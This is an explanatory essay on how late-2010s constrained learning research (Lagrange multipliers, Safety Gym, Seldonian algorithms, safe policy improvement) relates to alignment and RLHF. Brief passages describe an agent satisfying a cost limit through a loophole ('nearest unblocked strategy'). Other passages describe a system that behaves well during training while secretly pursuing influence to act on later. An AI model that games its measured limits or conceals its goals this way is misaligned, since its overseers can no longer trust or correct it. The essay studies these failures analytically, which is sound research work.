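# How constrained learning research of the late 2010s fed into AI alignment, and where the two diverged

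## What was constrained learning, and what counts as influence on alignment?

Constrained learning is a family of machine learning methods that train a system to do as well as possible on one measure while keeping other measures within stated limits. A bank might want to predict loan defaults as accurately as possible while turning down good borrowers at nearly the same rate in every ethnic group. A warehouse operator might want a robot to take the quickest route that keeps collisions below some number a month. Mathematicians had long studied optimisation under limits. In the second half of the 2010s, several research groups built learning algorithms around it and tested them on simulated robots, student records, online marketing and simulated insulin dosing.

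In the same years, other researchers took up *alignment*, the problem of making an AI system act as its users or designers intend, including where they wrote no explicit rule. Developers later used their methods to build the language models behind chatbots. Both groups of researchers worried that a system can score well on its objective and still behave badly. Understanding the mathematics first makes it easier to ask whether alignment researchers took tools from constrained learning or arrived at similar ones separately.

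### Limits and penalties

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, written θ. The *objective* f(θ) is the quantity that training is meant to increase, such as a classifier's accuracy. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the objective is the total *reward*, a score the system collects as it acts. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. A *cost* is a separate score that measures harm.

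Training can hold a cost down with a constraint or a penalty. A *constraint* sets a threshold that the cost must not exceed. A *penalty* subtracts the cost, multiplied by a fixed weight, from the objective, and training maximises the result without any threshold on the cost.

The difference sounds small, and a self-driving taxi shows why it matters. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated robot tasks, sketched the case without figures: a car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Suppose that the fare is $10. Driving fast, the car completes 10 trips a day and has 0.5 collisions; driving slowly, it completes 6 trips and has 0.05 collisions. With a fine of F dollars per collision, the car's daily takings are:

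fast: 100 − 0.5F

slow: 60 − 0.05F

Driving slowly earns more than driving fast once 0.45F exceeds 40, which means a fine above about $89, so a $100 fine results in a slow car. If the fare doubles, the break-even fine also doubles, to about $178, and the same $100 fine results in a fast car that crashes every other day, even though nobody decided to accept more collisions. By contrast, a limit of 0.1 collisions a day rules out fast driving at either fare, so a car that must keep to one speed will drive slowly.

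In its announcement, OpenAI described this as picking outcomes and leaving the trade-offs to the algorithm. The accompanying paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argues that a designer cannot work out before training which penalty weight corresponds to a desired level of safety. Too small a weight gives an unsafe system, and too large a weight may give one that learns nothing. Even a weight that leads to safe behaviour by the end of training does not ensure safe behaviour during it. Ray and colleagues add that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, past which reducing the cost further does not make the system meaningfully safer. A threshold can express that, whereas a penalty keeps rewarding reductions past that point.

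Some outcomes can be selected by a limit but not by any fixed penalty. Suppose the taxi has a third speed, which gives 6.2 trips and 0.1 collisions a day. At a $10 fare, this speed beats slow driving only if the fine is below $40, and it beats fast driving only if the fine is above $95, so no fine selects it. The limit of 0.1 collisions a day does. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove the same thing for a one-variable problem in *Position*, an essay arguing for constraints over fixed penalties. The problem is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some ε between 0 and 1. The answer is x = arcsin ε, but every penalty weight below 1 sends x to π/2, which breaks the limit, and every weight above 1 sends it to 0, which satisfies the limit but makes cos x larger than necessary. This can happen whenever the problem is *non-convex*, which roughly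 means that the curve of best achievable trade-offs has dents in it. With neural networks, there is seldom any guarantee that the curve has none.

In the same essay, Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty is often the better way to describe a soft preference, or a quantity for which nobody can name a sensible threshold. They also grant that penalties fit into ordinary training code with almost no extra work. They object specifically to using penalties for non-negotiable requirements, because training can then trade the requirement away, and a later cut in the penalty's weight looks like routine tuning even though it relaxes the rule.

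### The Lagrangian and its multiplier

In general form, with m limits at once, the constrained problem is:

maximise f(θ) subject to gᵢ(θ) ≤ dᵢ for i = 1, …, m

Here gᵢ(θ) is the i-th cost and dᵢ its threshold. The usual way to attack the problem is to fold everything into a single expression, the *Lagrangian*:

L(θ, λ) = f(θ) − Σᵢ λᵢ [gᵢ(θ) − dᵢ], with every λᵢ ≥ 0

Each λᵢ is a *Lagrange multiplier*, an adjustable penalty weight. The algorithm looks for the θ that maximizes L when the multipliers are chosen to minimize it. If θ breaks a limit, the bracket is positive, and increasing the multiplier lowers L without bound, which rules out that θ as a solution. If θ respects all the limits, L is smallest when the multipliers are zero, and it then equals the objective. The solution is therefore the θ with the highest objective among those that respect the limits.

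In practice the algorithm alternates two small steps:

λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η [gᵢ(θ) − dᵢ])

θ ← θ + α ∇L(θ, λ)

The first line raises a multiplier in proportion to how far its cost is over the threshold, lowers it when the cost is under, and keeps it from falling below zero. The second line moves the parameters in the direction that most increases L at the current multipliers, which is ordinary penalised training. The step sizes η and α set how fast the multipliers and parameters change, respectively. If η is zero, the multipliers stay at their starting values and, as Ramirez and colleagues point out, the method reduces to a fixed penalty.

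In the taxi example, the car has its two original speeds and a limit of 0.1 collisions a day. The fine starts at zero, the car chooses the more profitable speed each day, and η is set so that every 0.1 collisions over the limit adds $10 to the fine. At first the car drives fast and exceeds the limit by 0.4, so the fine rises by $40 a day until it reaches $120. Slow driving is then more profitable and keeps the car 0.05 under the limit, so the fine falls by $5 a day until it reaches $85. The car then drives fast for a day, and the fine jumps to $125. From there the pattern repeats every nine days, with one fast day and eight slow ones, and the average is exactly 0.1 collisions a day. If the fare doubles, the fine settles into the same cycle around $178, with the same average and no need for anyone to retune it.

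The cycle also exposes a weakness, which is that the limit holds on average but the car breaks it badly on one day in nine. Multiplier methods tend to oscillate like this, so practitioners damp the updates. With damping, Ramirez and colleagues recovered the right answer to the cosine problem at every limit they tested. They also trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude and none landed on the target, while 15 of the 20 multiplier step sizes they tried on the same grid did. The multiplier method reached 84% accuracy at the target, compared with 74% for the penalty that came closest to it. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a working penalty, so the experiment is evidence about how hard penalties are to tune, not about whether they can work. The multiplier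 method added about 5% to the computing time in that task and under 2% in a larger one.

A model may also respect a limit on its training examples but break it on new ones. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, worked out when this can be avoided. They proved that if a class of models can learn a task from a finite sample, it can also learn the task under constraints, and the number of examples required grows in the same way as without them. Classical theory does not give that assurance for penalties, because it covers the penalised sum but not each requirement within it. Their result is weaker for neural networks, where it allows an error in the objective that depends on how flexible the network is and how strict the limits are.

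### The constrained Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning needs one more definition, because its costs pile up over a sequence of actions. A *Markov decision process* is the standard model of such sequences. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, probabilities P of moving from one state to the next given the action taken, and a distribution of starting states μ. The value of a policy π is its expected total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1:

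J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

A *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, adds cost functions C₁, …, Cₘ and limits d₁, …, dₘ. Each cost has an expected discounted total, J_Cᵢ(π), computed the same way as the reward's. The task is to find the policy with the highest J(π) among those for which J_Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) took this formulation from a 1999 monograph by Eitan Altman and applied it to neural networks.

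Policies in a CMDP may act at random, which slightly changes the taxi's answer. Driving fast with probability one in nine earns about $64 a day with 0.1 collisions on average, so it beats always driving slowly. The multiplier method had in effect found that mixture. In a CMDP, the best value under the limits equals the best value of the multiplier problem, a property known as a zero *duality gap*. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) cites this property to explain why the method reaches the optimal policy given unlimited data, and still lists the method as a common one. However, the limit applies to an expected total, so a policy can satisfy it and still do something dreadful on rare occasions.

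### Three lines of work

One line of research concerned systems that act. *Safe policy improvement* means changing a policy only when the data show, with stated confidence, that the new one is no worse than a chosen baseline. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), the user chooses a minimum performance and a tolerated probability of falling below it. The algorithm searches for a candidate policy on one part of the data, tests it on the rest, and returns "No Solution Found" if the candidate fails. Constrained reinforcement learning, a closely related approach, keeps reward and cost separate and limits the cost. Achiam and colleagues aimed to nearly satisfy the limits at every update during training, arguing that a robot arm learning beside people cannot be free to try everything.

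Fair classification dealt with one-off decisions about people, such as loans and jobs. Its constraints limit statistical differences between groups. *Demographic parity* requires a classifier to give positive predictions at the same rate in every group. *Equalized odds* requires equal rates among people with the same true outcome. For example, reliable borrowers must face the same chance of rejection whatever their race. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) wrote both as linear limits on a classifier's average behaviour and minimised error subject to them. Its algorithm is a game in which one player picks classifiers and the other raises the multipliers on whichever limits the classifiers violate. The average of many rounds approaches the best fair classifier. The mathematics is the same as in the taxi example, except that the constraint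 is on the gap between groups instead of on collisions.

Other researchers cared most about the chance that the algorithm itself returns something bad. Data are a random sample, and a solution that looks acceptable on one sample may not be. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, therefore put the constraint on the algorithm, in a framework they named Seldonian:

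Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

D is the data, a(D) is the solution that algorithm a returns, g is a user-supplied measure of undesirable behaviour, and δ is the tolerated probability of failure. With δ at 0.05, at most one data set in twenty should lead to an unacceptable solution. Safe policy improvement has the same logic, and Philip Thomas worked on both. The paper explicitly sets aside the problems of giving machines human-like values and of preventing bad behaviour that the user never thought of.

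### Alignment and reinforcement learning from human feedback

Alignment researchers started with goals that users cannot write down. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) asked how to create agents that act as the user intends, given that users often have only an implicit grasp of what they want. They proposed learning the reward from interaction with the user and then training the agent on it. Constrained learning, at least as its founders practised it, assumed that somebody could state the cost and the threshold. That is probably the deepest difference between the two programmes, although a designer could learn a cost from people's judgements too.

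*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) brought this idea to language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied a three-step version to OpenAI's GPT-3, using judgements from about 40 contractors.

1. The contractors write good answers to prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. This took about 13,000 prompts and produced a reference model.
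2. For some 33,000 further prompts, contractors rank between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict the rankings. For a prompt x with preferred answer y₁ and rejected answer y₂, training minimises −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where r is the reward model's score and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gap between two scores thus stands for the odds that a person prefers one answer to the other.
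3. The language model, now treated as a policy whose actions are words, trains by reinforcement learning to earn high scores on about 31,000 prompts.

In the third step the model could drift into odd text that happens to score well. The objective therefore contains a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving the model's output distribution away from that of the reference model:

maximise E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

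The full version adds a separately weighted term that rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. Contractors preferred the largest resulting model's answers to the original GPT-3's about 85% of the time, and they also preferred the answers of a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters.

This formula resembles the Lagrangian, but β is only a weight, and the objective sets no threshold for how far the model may move. It also has no separate term for harm. A single score combines the contractors' views on usefulness and harm, so someone has to decide which comes first when the two conflict. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first during training, but asked the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

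### Adopted, rediscovered, abandoned

Similar formulas are weak evidence of influence, so this report looks for a documented link. An idea counts as *adopted* if later alignment work uses it and either cites the earlier research or shares an author with it. It counts as *rediscovered* if it reappears in alignment work with neither link, and as *abandoned* if alignment work stopped pursuing it. For example, a paper might describe training a chatbot with a separate cost for harm and a multiplier that rises whenever the cost passes a threshold. The idea is adopted if the paper cites the constrained reinforcement learning papers of 2017 to 2019, and rediscovered if it derives the same scheme from a textbook and cites none of them. An idea that a paper cites in passing but doesn't use is neither adopted nor rediscovered.

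That last condition matters because many cited works have little influence on the papers that cite them. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020), in *Status drives how we cite*, asked 9,380 authors how much particular references in their own papers had influenced their research choices. Of the 17,154 references they rated, 54% had minor influence or less. They had come across roughly four in ten only after the early stage of the project, when the main choices were often already made. The estimated chance that a reference had major influence rose with its citation count, from about 6% for a work with a single citation to about 16% for one with a thousand. *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* (2025) adds that a citation can reflect an author's reputation or a journal's visibility instead of influence.

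The opposite error, overlooking influence that left no direct citation, is harder to catch. Once an idea becomes common knowledge, people use it without citing its source. Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, searched the full text of physics papers for phrases that unmistakably point to a known discovery, and found that the founding papers drew about as many mentions without a citation as with one. The more widely physicists discussed a topic, the less often they cited its origin. For most of the topics examined closely, around 60% of the uncited mentions were in papers that cited another work that did cite the original. A search for direct citations alone would therefore mistake some adopted ideas for rediscoveries, so it is worth checking at least whether the works a paper cites cite the original. How far the physics figures apply to machine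 learning is uncertain, though the same study found the pattern in computer science topics too.

Two groups that both use a multiplier may have drawn on the same older source rather than on each other. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) dates the alternating scheme for multipliers to 1958, and any engineer who has taken a course in optimisation knows it. A shared multiplier is therefore weaker evidence of influence than a more specific similarity, such as a held-out safety test or an algorithm with the same name.

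A shared author is better evidence of contact than a citation, but someone who once worked on constraints may change their mind when they change fields, and may bring only a general habit of thought to alignment. "Abandoned" is the least certain label, because it rests on a lack of published work, and AI companies do not publish everything they do in training. An idea missing from the literature since 2020 may have been dropped, or it may still be used in a commercial system that no paper describes.

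## Did researchers at the time think constraints could solve alignment?

In November 2019, two papers proposed building limits into learning systems. OpenAI released Safety Gym with a paper by Ray and colleagues on the 21st. The next day, *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, by Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, introduced the Seldonian framework to readers of *Science*. The timing seems coincidental, since the journal had first received the manuscript three years earlier.

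Neither Thomas and colleagues nor Ray and colleagues thought that constraints would solve alignment. Thomas's group wrote that their framework does not address it, and Ray's group argued only that constraints would help the methods that do. Both groups held that a safety requirement needs its own measure, separate from performance. They criticized earlier methods that guaranteed only that a system's main score would not fall, because a policy can earn a higher score while doing more harm. They disagreed with alignment researchers about who would write the safety measure and how much it would help once written.

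### Harms that the user can name

Thomas and colleagues say on their first page, as they did in their 2017 paper, that their work does not address human-like values or harms that the user never considered. They cite a 2016 article by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, on values, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 list of research problems by Dario Amodei and others, on unforeseen harms. They knew the alignment literature, then, and chose a narrower problem: users often know what they want to forbid but have no effective way to stop an algorithm from doing it.

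Their supplement illustrates this with Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, that a robot may not harm a human. A user could try to enforce the law by allowing only neural networks that behave safely, but would not know which networks those are. The user could instead subtract a penalty for harm from the reward, but with limited data, a learning algorithm often returns a network that does not maximize that score and may still hurt somebody. The Seldonian framework makes the expert who designs the algorithm responsible for meeting the requirement, so the user only has to state it.

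Stating it can take very little. In the reinforcement learning version, the user supplies a score r′(H) for each history H, the record of one run of decisions. The score can be as crude as −1 if something unacceptable happened and 0 if nothing did. The algorithm then keeps the following quantity at or below zero, with the stated confidence:

g(θ) = E[ r′(H) | θ₀ ] − E[ r′(H) | θ ]

Here θ₀ is the current policy and θ the proposed one. With those scores, each expectation is minus the probability of an unacceptable run, so

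g(θ) = Pr(unacceptable run | θ) − Pr(unacceptable run | θ₀)

and g(θ) ≤ 0 means that the new policy is no more likely to go wrong than the old one. As Thomas and colleagues point out, the user needs only to recognise undesirable behaviour, without knowing how often each policy would lead to it.

This is close to the premise of alignment research, that people can judge behaviour they cannot specify. But a harm that the user overlooks scores 0 under both policies, so the new policy could make that harm ten times as common and still pass.

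### Learning the objective from people

Alignment researchers of the same years worked on the two problems that Thomas and colleagues had set aside. Russell argued in the 2016 article, and at length in the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, that the mistake is giving a machine a fixed objective at all. People cannot list everything they care about, and a capable optimiser will sacrifice whatever they leave out. Russell proposed machines that aim to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and treat human behaviour as evidence about them. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, because they may have noticed a harm that it missed.

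The argument applies to constraints as well as to rewards. If a taxi has a fixed objective and a fixed limit of 0.1 collisions a day, neither deters it from blocking ambulances. Designers can add a second limit to cover ambulances once somebody has thought of them, but harms that nobody has thought of remain possible.

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues made learning from people a working method. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip was better. From about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot learned to do backflips, a movement that is hard to capture in a hand-written reward. The 2018 agenda by Leike and colleagues proposed extending this method to tasks that people struggle to judge, by having already trained systems help with the judging. It also listed learned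 side-constraints among the techniques that might prevent unacceptable outcomes. Research on constraints and research on learning from people competed for attention more than they contradicted each other, and Amodei was an author in both.

Learning from people has its own specification problem. The *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, a survey with links to more than 300 articles, explains that a system inferring values from behaviour has to separate what people want from the mistakes they make. Someone who loses a game of chess may have wanted to lose or may play badly, and the moves alone do not show which. The system therefore needs a model of human error, and a wrong model can lead it to the wrong values. According to the review, a system that stays uncertain and keeps learning from people would become more aligned over time if its designers had specified everything else correctly, a condition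 it calls "a big if". Learned objectives therefore also move the difficulty, from writing down a goal to modelling the people who reveal it. Unlike a hand-written cost function, however, they can improve as people react to new harms, without anyone rewriting a formula.

### Does a constraint only move the problem?

Ray and colleagues discussed the main objection to constrained reinforcement learning, that it is "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it". They wrote that alignment in reinforcement learning fails mostly because a reward that looks correct turns out to encourage unsafe behaviour. Constrained reinforcement learning still needs that reward, and a badly designed cost function can also produce an unsafe agent.

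Suppose the taxi's cost function counts a collision only when a sensor in the bumper registers an impact. The car can then scrape cyclists with its mirrors and stay under its limit, because the algorithm is limiting bumper impacts rather than all collisions. Constraints fix a different error, in which the designer measures the right quantities but sets the wrong trade-off between them. The $100 fine failed in this way when the fare doubled, although the car had counted both trips and collisions correctly. In its announcement, OpenAI called picking such trade-offs a key part of what makes reward design hard. Constraints probably help a great deal with alignment if most failures come from bad trade-offs, but little if most come from harms that nobody measured. Ray and colleagues do not estimate the proportions.

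Researchers at the time claimed that cost functions can express a vast range of requirements, based on the *reward hypothesis*, the idea that reward functions can describe everything people mean by goals and purposes. But a cost function that can express nearly anything can also express nearly any mistake, so designing one should be about as hard as designing a reward function.

The reply to the critic starts from the point that techniques for learning a reward from human data can also learn a cost. As engineering this is hard to dispute. A network that can learn which of two answers people prefer can presumably learn which of the two they find more harmful. There is a snag, though, which the paper does not discuss. Training on comparisons of the kind used in RLHF depends only on the difference between two scores, so for a learned cost c and any constant k,

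σ( [c(x, y₁) + k] − [c(x, y₂) + k] ) = σ( c(x, y₁) − c(x, y₂) )

Adding 5 to every cost fits the comparisons equally well but changes which answers exceed a threshold of 3. Comparisons alone therefore cannot set a limit, so somebody also has to label some outcomes as acceptable or unacceptable, which takes a modest amount of extra work. The bigger problem is that this concedes much of the critic's argument. If human judgement supplies the cost, then human judgement, rather than the constraint, solves the specification problem, and the constraint needs some other justification.

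Ray and colleagues conjecture that constraints could help with alignment in two ways. Constraints may make safety requirements easier to learn and to transfer between tasks, and they may make agents meet those requirements more robustly. For the first claim, the researchers reason that a learning algorithm generally needs fewer examples when it builds in knowledge of a problem's structure, because it then searches a smaller and more useful set of solutions. They see the split between "do"s and "don't"s in instructions as this kind of structure.

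The general principle is sound, but it saves data only where people can judge what a system should do separately from what it shouldn't. They can for a robot arm, since assembling a widget and hitting a worker are separate events. It is much less clear that they can for language. One danger the paper lists is a question-answering system that gives misleading answers about medical emergencies. There the "do" is to answer correctly and the "don't" is to answer incorrectly, so a reward and a cost would grade the same property of the same sentence. A system could also satisfy the prohibition by refusing to answer, which leaves the person in the emergency without help. Whether a separate cost model saves or wastes human effort is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between robots and chatbots.

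Ray and colleagues argue for transfer by comparing two factory jobs. A learned reward for assembling widgets may have little to do with assembling "doodads", but a rule against striking a human matters in both. This is the most persuasive part of their reply, though they say only that a learned prohibition "seems more likely" to transfer. A rule written in words does apply to both jobs, but a learned cost function is a network fitted to examples from particular places, and one fitted to factory footage may not recognise a blow in a kitchen.

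Safe behaviour may not transfer to a new task even when the cost function transfers perfectly. One of the paper's open problems is the case where the task changes but the safety requirements stay the same. Training on the new task can overwrite what the network learned before, a failure called *catastrophic forgetting*, and the agent may start to break limits it used to keep.

The Safety Gym experiments bear only on the conjecture about robustness. Multiplier methods kept costs much closer to the limit than unconstrained training did, but the designers had written those costs by hand, by default as 1 when the robot did something forbidden and 0 otherwise. The experiments tested how well an algorithm enforces a known cost, but did not test whether people's judgements can supply a good one. Ray and colleagues recommended research on combining constrained training with costs drawn from human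 judgements.

Researchers in the field are still concerned about how to design the cost function. In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) describe having to design reward and cost functions as the drawback of the usual methods.

### How alignment researchers received the idea

Shah had raised the specification problem before Safety Gym appeared. In the summer of 2019, Shah's weekly digest, the Alignment Newsletter, covered a method by Jaime Fisac and colleagues for constraints that must hold at every moment. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up scores over time, so a large reward later can make up for a violation now. Their method prevents this by scoring a run by its worst moment. Shah liked that this would take only a small change to the code and welcomed progress on constrained agents for complex tasks, but noted that it all assumed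 somebody had specified the constraint.

Two readers gave differing opinions of Safety Gym in the Alignment Newsletter that December. One, a contributor named Flo, was excited and expected the clear formalism, the ready-made tasks and OpenAI's prestige to draw more machine learning researchers into the subject. Flo accepted that constraints might merely shift the burden of specification from the reward to the cost, but was somewhat optimistic for a reason that Ray and colleagues had not given. People often seem to think in terms of limits and rough goals, and seldom in exact trade-offs, so they may make fewer mistakes when they state a limit than when they choose a weight. Flo also wondered whether constrained systems would provide new examples of the "nearest unblocked strategy", a failure in which a system barred from one harmful plan switches to a similar plan that the rule does not cover,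 as with the taxi that scrapes cyclists with its mirrors.

Shah was more skeptical, arguing that an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its constraints has to violate them to learn what they are. Training therefore cannot be free of violations unless the agent has some other source of information, such as an overseer who steps in. Ray and colleagues had conceded much of this, writing that agents trained with standard methods must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. Shah also had doubts about the kind of danger being addressed, and usually worried more about a system that works against people because its goals differ from theirs than about one that does not know what they want to forbid.

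The *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* describes how training might produce such a system. Training selects for good behaviour on the training tasks, but a system could behave well on them while pursuing a different goal, such as gaining influence, and act on that goal once it had the power to. It could keep its costs below every threshold throughout training, leaving the multiplier nothing to correct. In 2019 this was an argument about future systems, and it applies equally to a learned reward, which also evaluates only the behaviour that occurs during training.

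The review covers safe reinforcement learning under robustness, separately from its discussion of values. It says that avoiding mistakes during training requires either a formal definition of a mistake or an overseer who can intervene before one happens. It then suggests that robustness against every mistake is unrealistic, since people don't achieve it either, and that a better goal is a system that always tries to do what people want. On that view, constrained learning is useful engineering for a secondary problem. However, these reactions come from a small group. Shah edited the newsletter, and the review thanks the newsletter's team for its help, so the agreement between the two is weak evidence of what alignment researchers in general believed.

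### Failures outside the training loop

A different objection came from researchers who study the social effects of technology. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) argue that the formal vocabulary of AI safety leaves out much of what goes wrong once a system is in use. Although dated 2024, their workshop paper belongs to the earlier debate, since it cites nothing later than 2020. They took three problems from the list by Amodei and others, including safe exploration, which Safety Gym was built to study, and matched each with real cases.

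In two fatal crashes, the cars had working safety mechanisms that the people responsible did not use. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and its operator was distracted by a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators had behaved on their trips but rarely did, and the US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the crash to the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a 2016 Tesla crash in Florida, the driver could have overridden Autopilot but relied on it too much and did not react.

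A limit on collisions during training would have constrained the driving software, but it would not have made Uber's managers check on their operators. The formalism also doesn't settle who chooses the limit. If a taxi company picks 0.1 collisions a day, the company collects the fares while pedestrians and other drivers bear much of the risk. Raji and Dobbe object that the usual definitions assume well-meaning designers whose systems depart from their intentions, when companies sometimes knowingly accept a harm. They cite Netflix, which faced a class action for exposing customers' viewing records in a contest to improve its recommendations, and they ask for the people affected to have a say in safety requirements. The same complaint applies to the framework of Thomas and colleagues, which lets "the user" define unacceptable behaviour. The user may be an employer screening job applicants,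 who can set that definition without consulting them.

Another of their cases supports the critique that constraints move the problem. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on an advisory tool built on IBM's Watson. Privacy laws kept patient records out of reach, so the tool based its recommendations on official guidelines and journal articles. Regulators then approved a new cancer drug based on results from only 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions. Strictly limiting how far the tool could depart from the old guidelines would have made it safer by that measure but worse for lung cancer patients.

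Raji and Dobbe conclude that researchers should derive safety problems from case studies and keep checking them against practice. But they picked a handful of cases to fit the categories, so those cases cannot show how common such failures are. They also stretch the idea of safe exploration by applying it to a company that gathers road data for later development, which is quite different from an algorithm that learns by trying dangerous actions. The technical faults were also real, and if Uber's software had recognised the pedestrian in time, the operator's phone might not have mattered.

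## What became of safe policy improvement?

Safe policy improvement avoids part of the dispute over who should write the limits, because its limit is the performance of the policy already in use. A hospital that finds its current treatment rules acceptable only needs evidence that the new ones are no worse. Researchers kept developing this idea for systems that learn from stored data, but the people who built RLHF did not adopt it. The KL penalty in RLHF also keeps a new model close to an old one, but it came from control theory. A version of safe policy improvement for human feedback, co-written by Philip Thomas, appeared only in 2025.

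### Testing a new policy on old data

The method has to estimate how a policy would perform without running it. Stored records show what happened under the old policy, and the new one would have acted differently. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by reweighting the records. A *trajectory* is the record of one run, with its states, actions and rewards. Its weight is the probability of its actions under the new policy, divided by their probability under the old one:

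w = ∏ₜ π_new(aₜ|sₜ) / π_old(aₜ|sₜ)

Multiplying each trajectory's total reward by its weight and averaging the results gives an estimate of the new policy's return. The estimate is right on average, as long as the old policy has some chance of taking any action the new one might take.

Suppose a shop's website shows advertisement A to 80% of visitors and B to the other 20%. Out of 100 visitors, 8 of the 80 who see A click on it, and so do 4 of the 20 who see B, so the click rate is 12%. A proposed policy reverses the proportions. Each visit with B then has a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, each visit with A has a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the estimated click rate is:

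(8 × 0.25 + 4 × 4) / 100 = 18%

Four clicks account for 16 of the estimate's 18 percentage points, so the apparent gain may be due to chance. To account for such uncertainty, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, computed a lower confidence bound, a figure that the true return exceeds with a chosen probability. The shop's weighted results have a standard deviation of about 0.79, and an ordinary t-test puts the 95% lower bound near 5%. This is below the 12% the shop already gets, so it should keep its old policy for now. If the proportions stayed the same, it would need about 460 visits to lift the bound above 12%.

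The same three researchers built their policy improvement algorithm on such bounds and compared three ways of computing them. A concentration inequality requires no assumption about the shape of the data, so it is the most cautious. The t-test requires the average to be roughly normally distributed. The bootstrap, which resamples the data 2,000 times, usually gives the tightest bound but can exceed its stated error rate. All three depend on the future resembling the past, which is doubtful in a business like advertising, where companies often retrain their policies daily because customers change.

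Searching for a good policy creates a further problem. If an algorithm tests two policies on the same data, and each has a 5% chance of passing wrongly, the chance that at least one does so can reach 10%. With thousands of policies, a false pass is almost certain. Thomas and colleagues therefore searched on one fifth of the data and kept the rest for a single test of a single candidate. When data were scarce, the search still tended to pick policies that had merely been lucky, so they mixed the candidate π with the initial policy π₀:

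π_mixed = α π + (1 − α) π₀

With α at 0.5, for example, if the initial policy takes an action 40% of the time, the new policy must take it between 20% and 70% of the time. The algorithm chooses α by repeatedly fitting on part of the search data and checking on the rest. Safe policy improvement had its own way of keeping a policy near a reference in 2015, for much the same reason that RLHF researchers later gave, which is that estimates become unreliable far from the data they are based on.

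On Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which a car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley, the algorithms needed 900 trajectories to certify a better policy using the most cautious bound, or 400 with mixing. With the bootstrap, they needed as few as 50. They wrongly certified a policy less than 0.6% of the time, when the allowed rate was 5%. They made no such errors on a small grid task or on a marketing task built from a large company's data.

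The guarantee weakens with repeated use. The 2015 paper stated that the chance of ever accepting a bad policy over k rounds is at most 2δ, where δ is the tolerated error in each round. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to kδ. With δ at 5%, the bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds, so a company that updates its policy weekly would have no overall guarantee after five months unless it used a smaller δ.

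Long sequences are a worse problem, because the weights multiply. If the new policy is four times as likely as the old one to take each of 20 actions, the trajectory's weight is about a trillion. A language model that raises the probability of every word in a 500-word answer by 10% gives that answer a weight of about 5 × 10²⁰. One logged answer could then outweigh all the others, which makes this kind of importance sampling nearly useless for checking a chatbot's long replies.

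### Copying the old policy where data are scarce

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) avoided importance weights. Its method, SPIBB, counts how often each action appears in each state in the data. If the count is below a threshold N, the new policy must give that action the same probability as the old policy, called the *baseline*. For the other actions, it can use whatever probabilities look best in a model of the environment estimated from the data.

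Suppose the baseline picks four actions with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%, and the last two appear fewer than N times. Those two keep their 10% each, and the other 80% goes to whichever well-tested action has the higher estimated value.

Laroche and colleagues proved that, with probability 1 − δ, the new policy falls short of the baseline by at most

ζ = [4V / (1 − γ)] √[ (2/N) log( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ ) ] − (estimated improvement)

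Here V is the largest possible return, γ the discount factor, and |S| and |A| the numbers of states and actions. The bound shrinks very slowly as N grows. The grid task had 25 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. With N = 10 and δ = 0.05, the bound allows a shortfall of about 180, though no policy can score above 1 in this task. The evidence that a small threshold gives any protection therefore comes from experiments.

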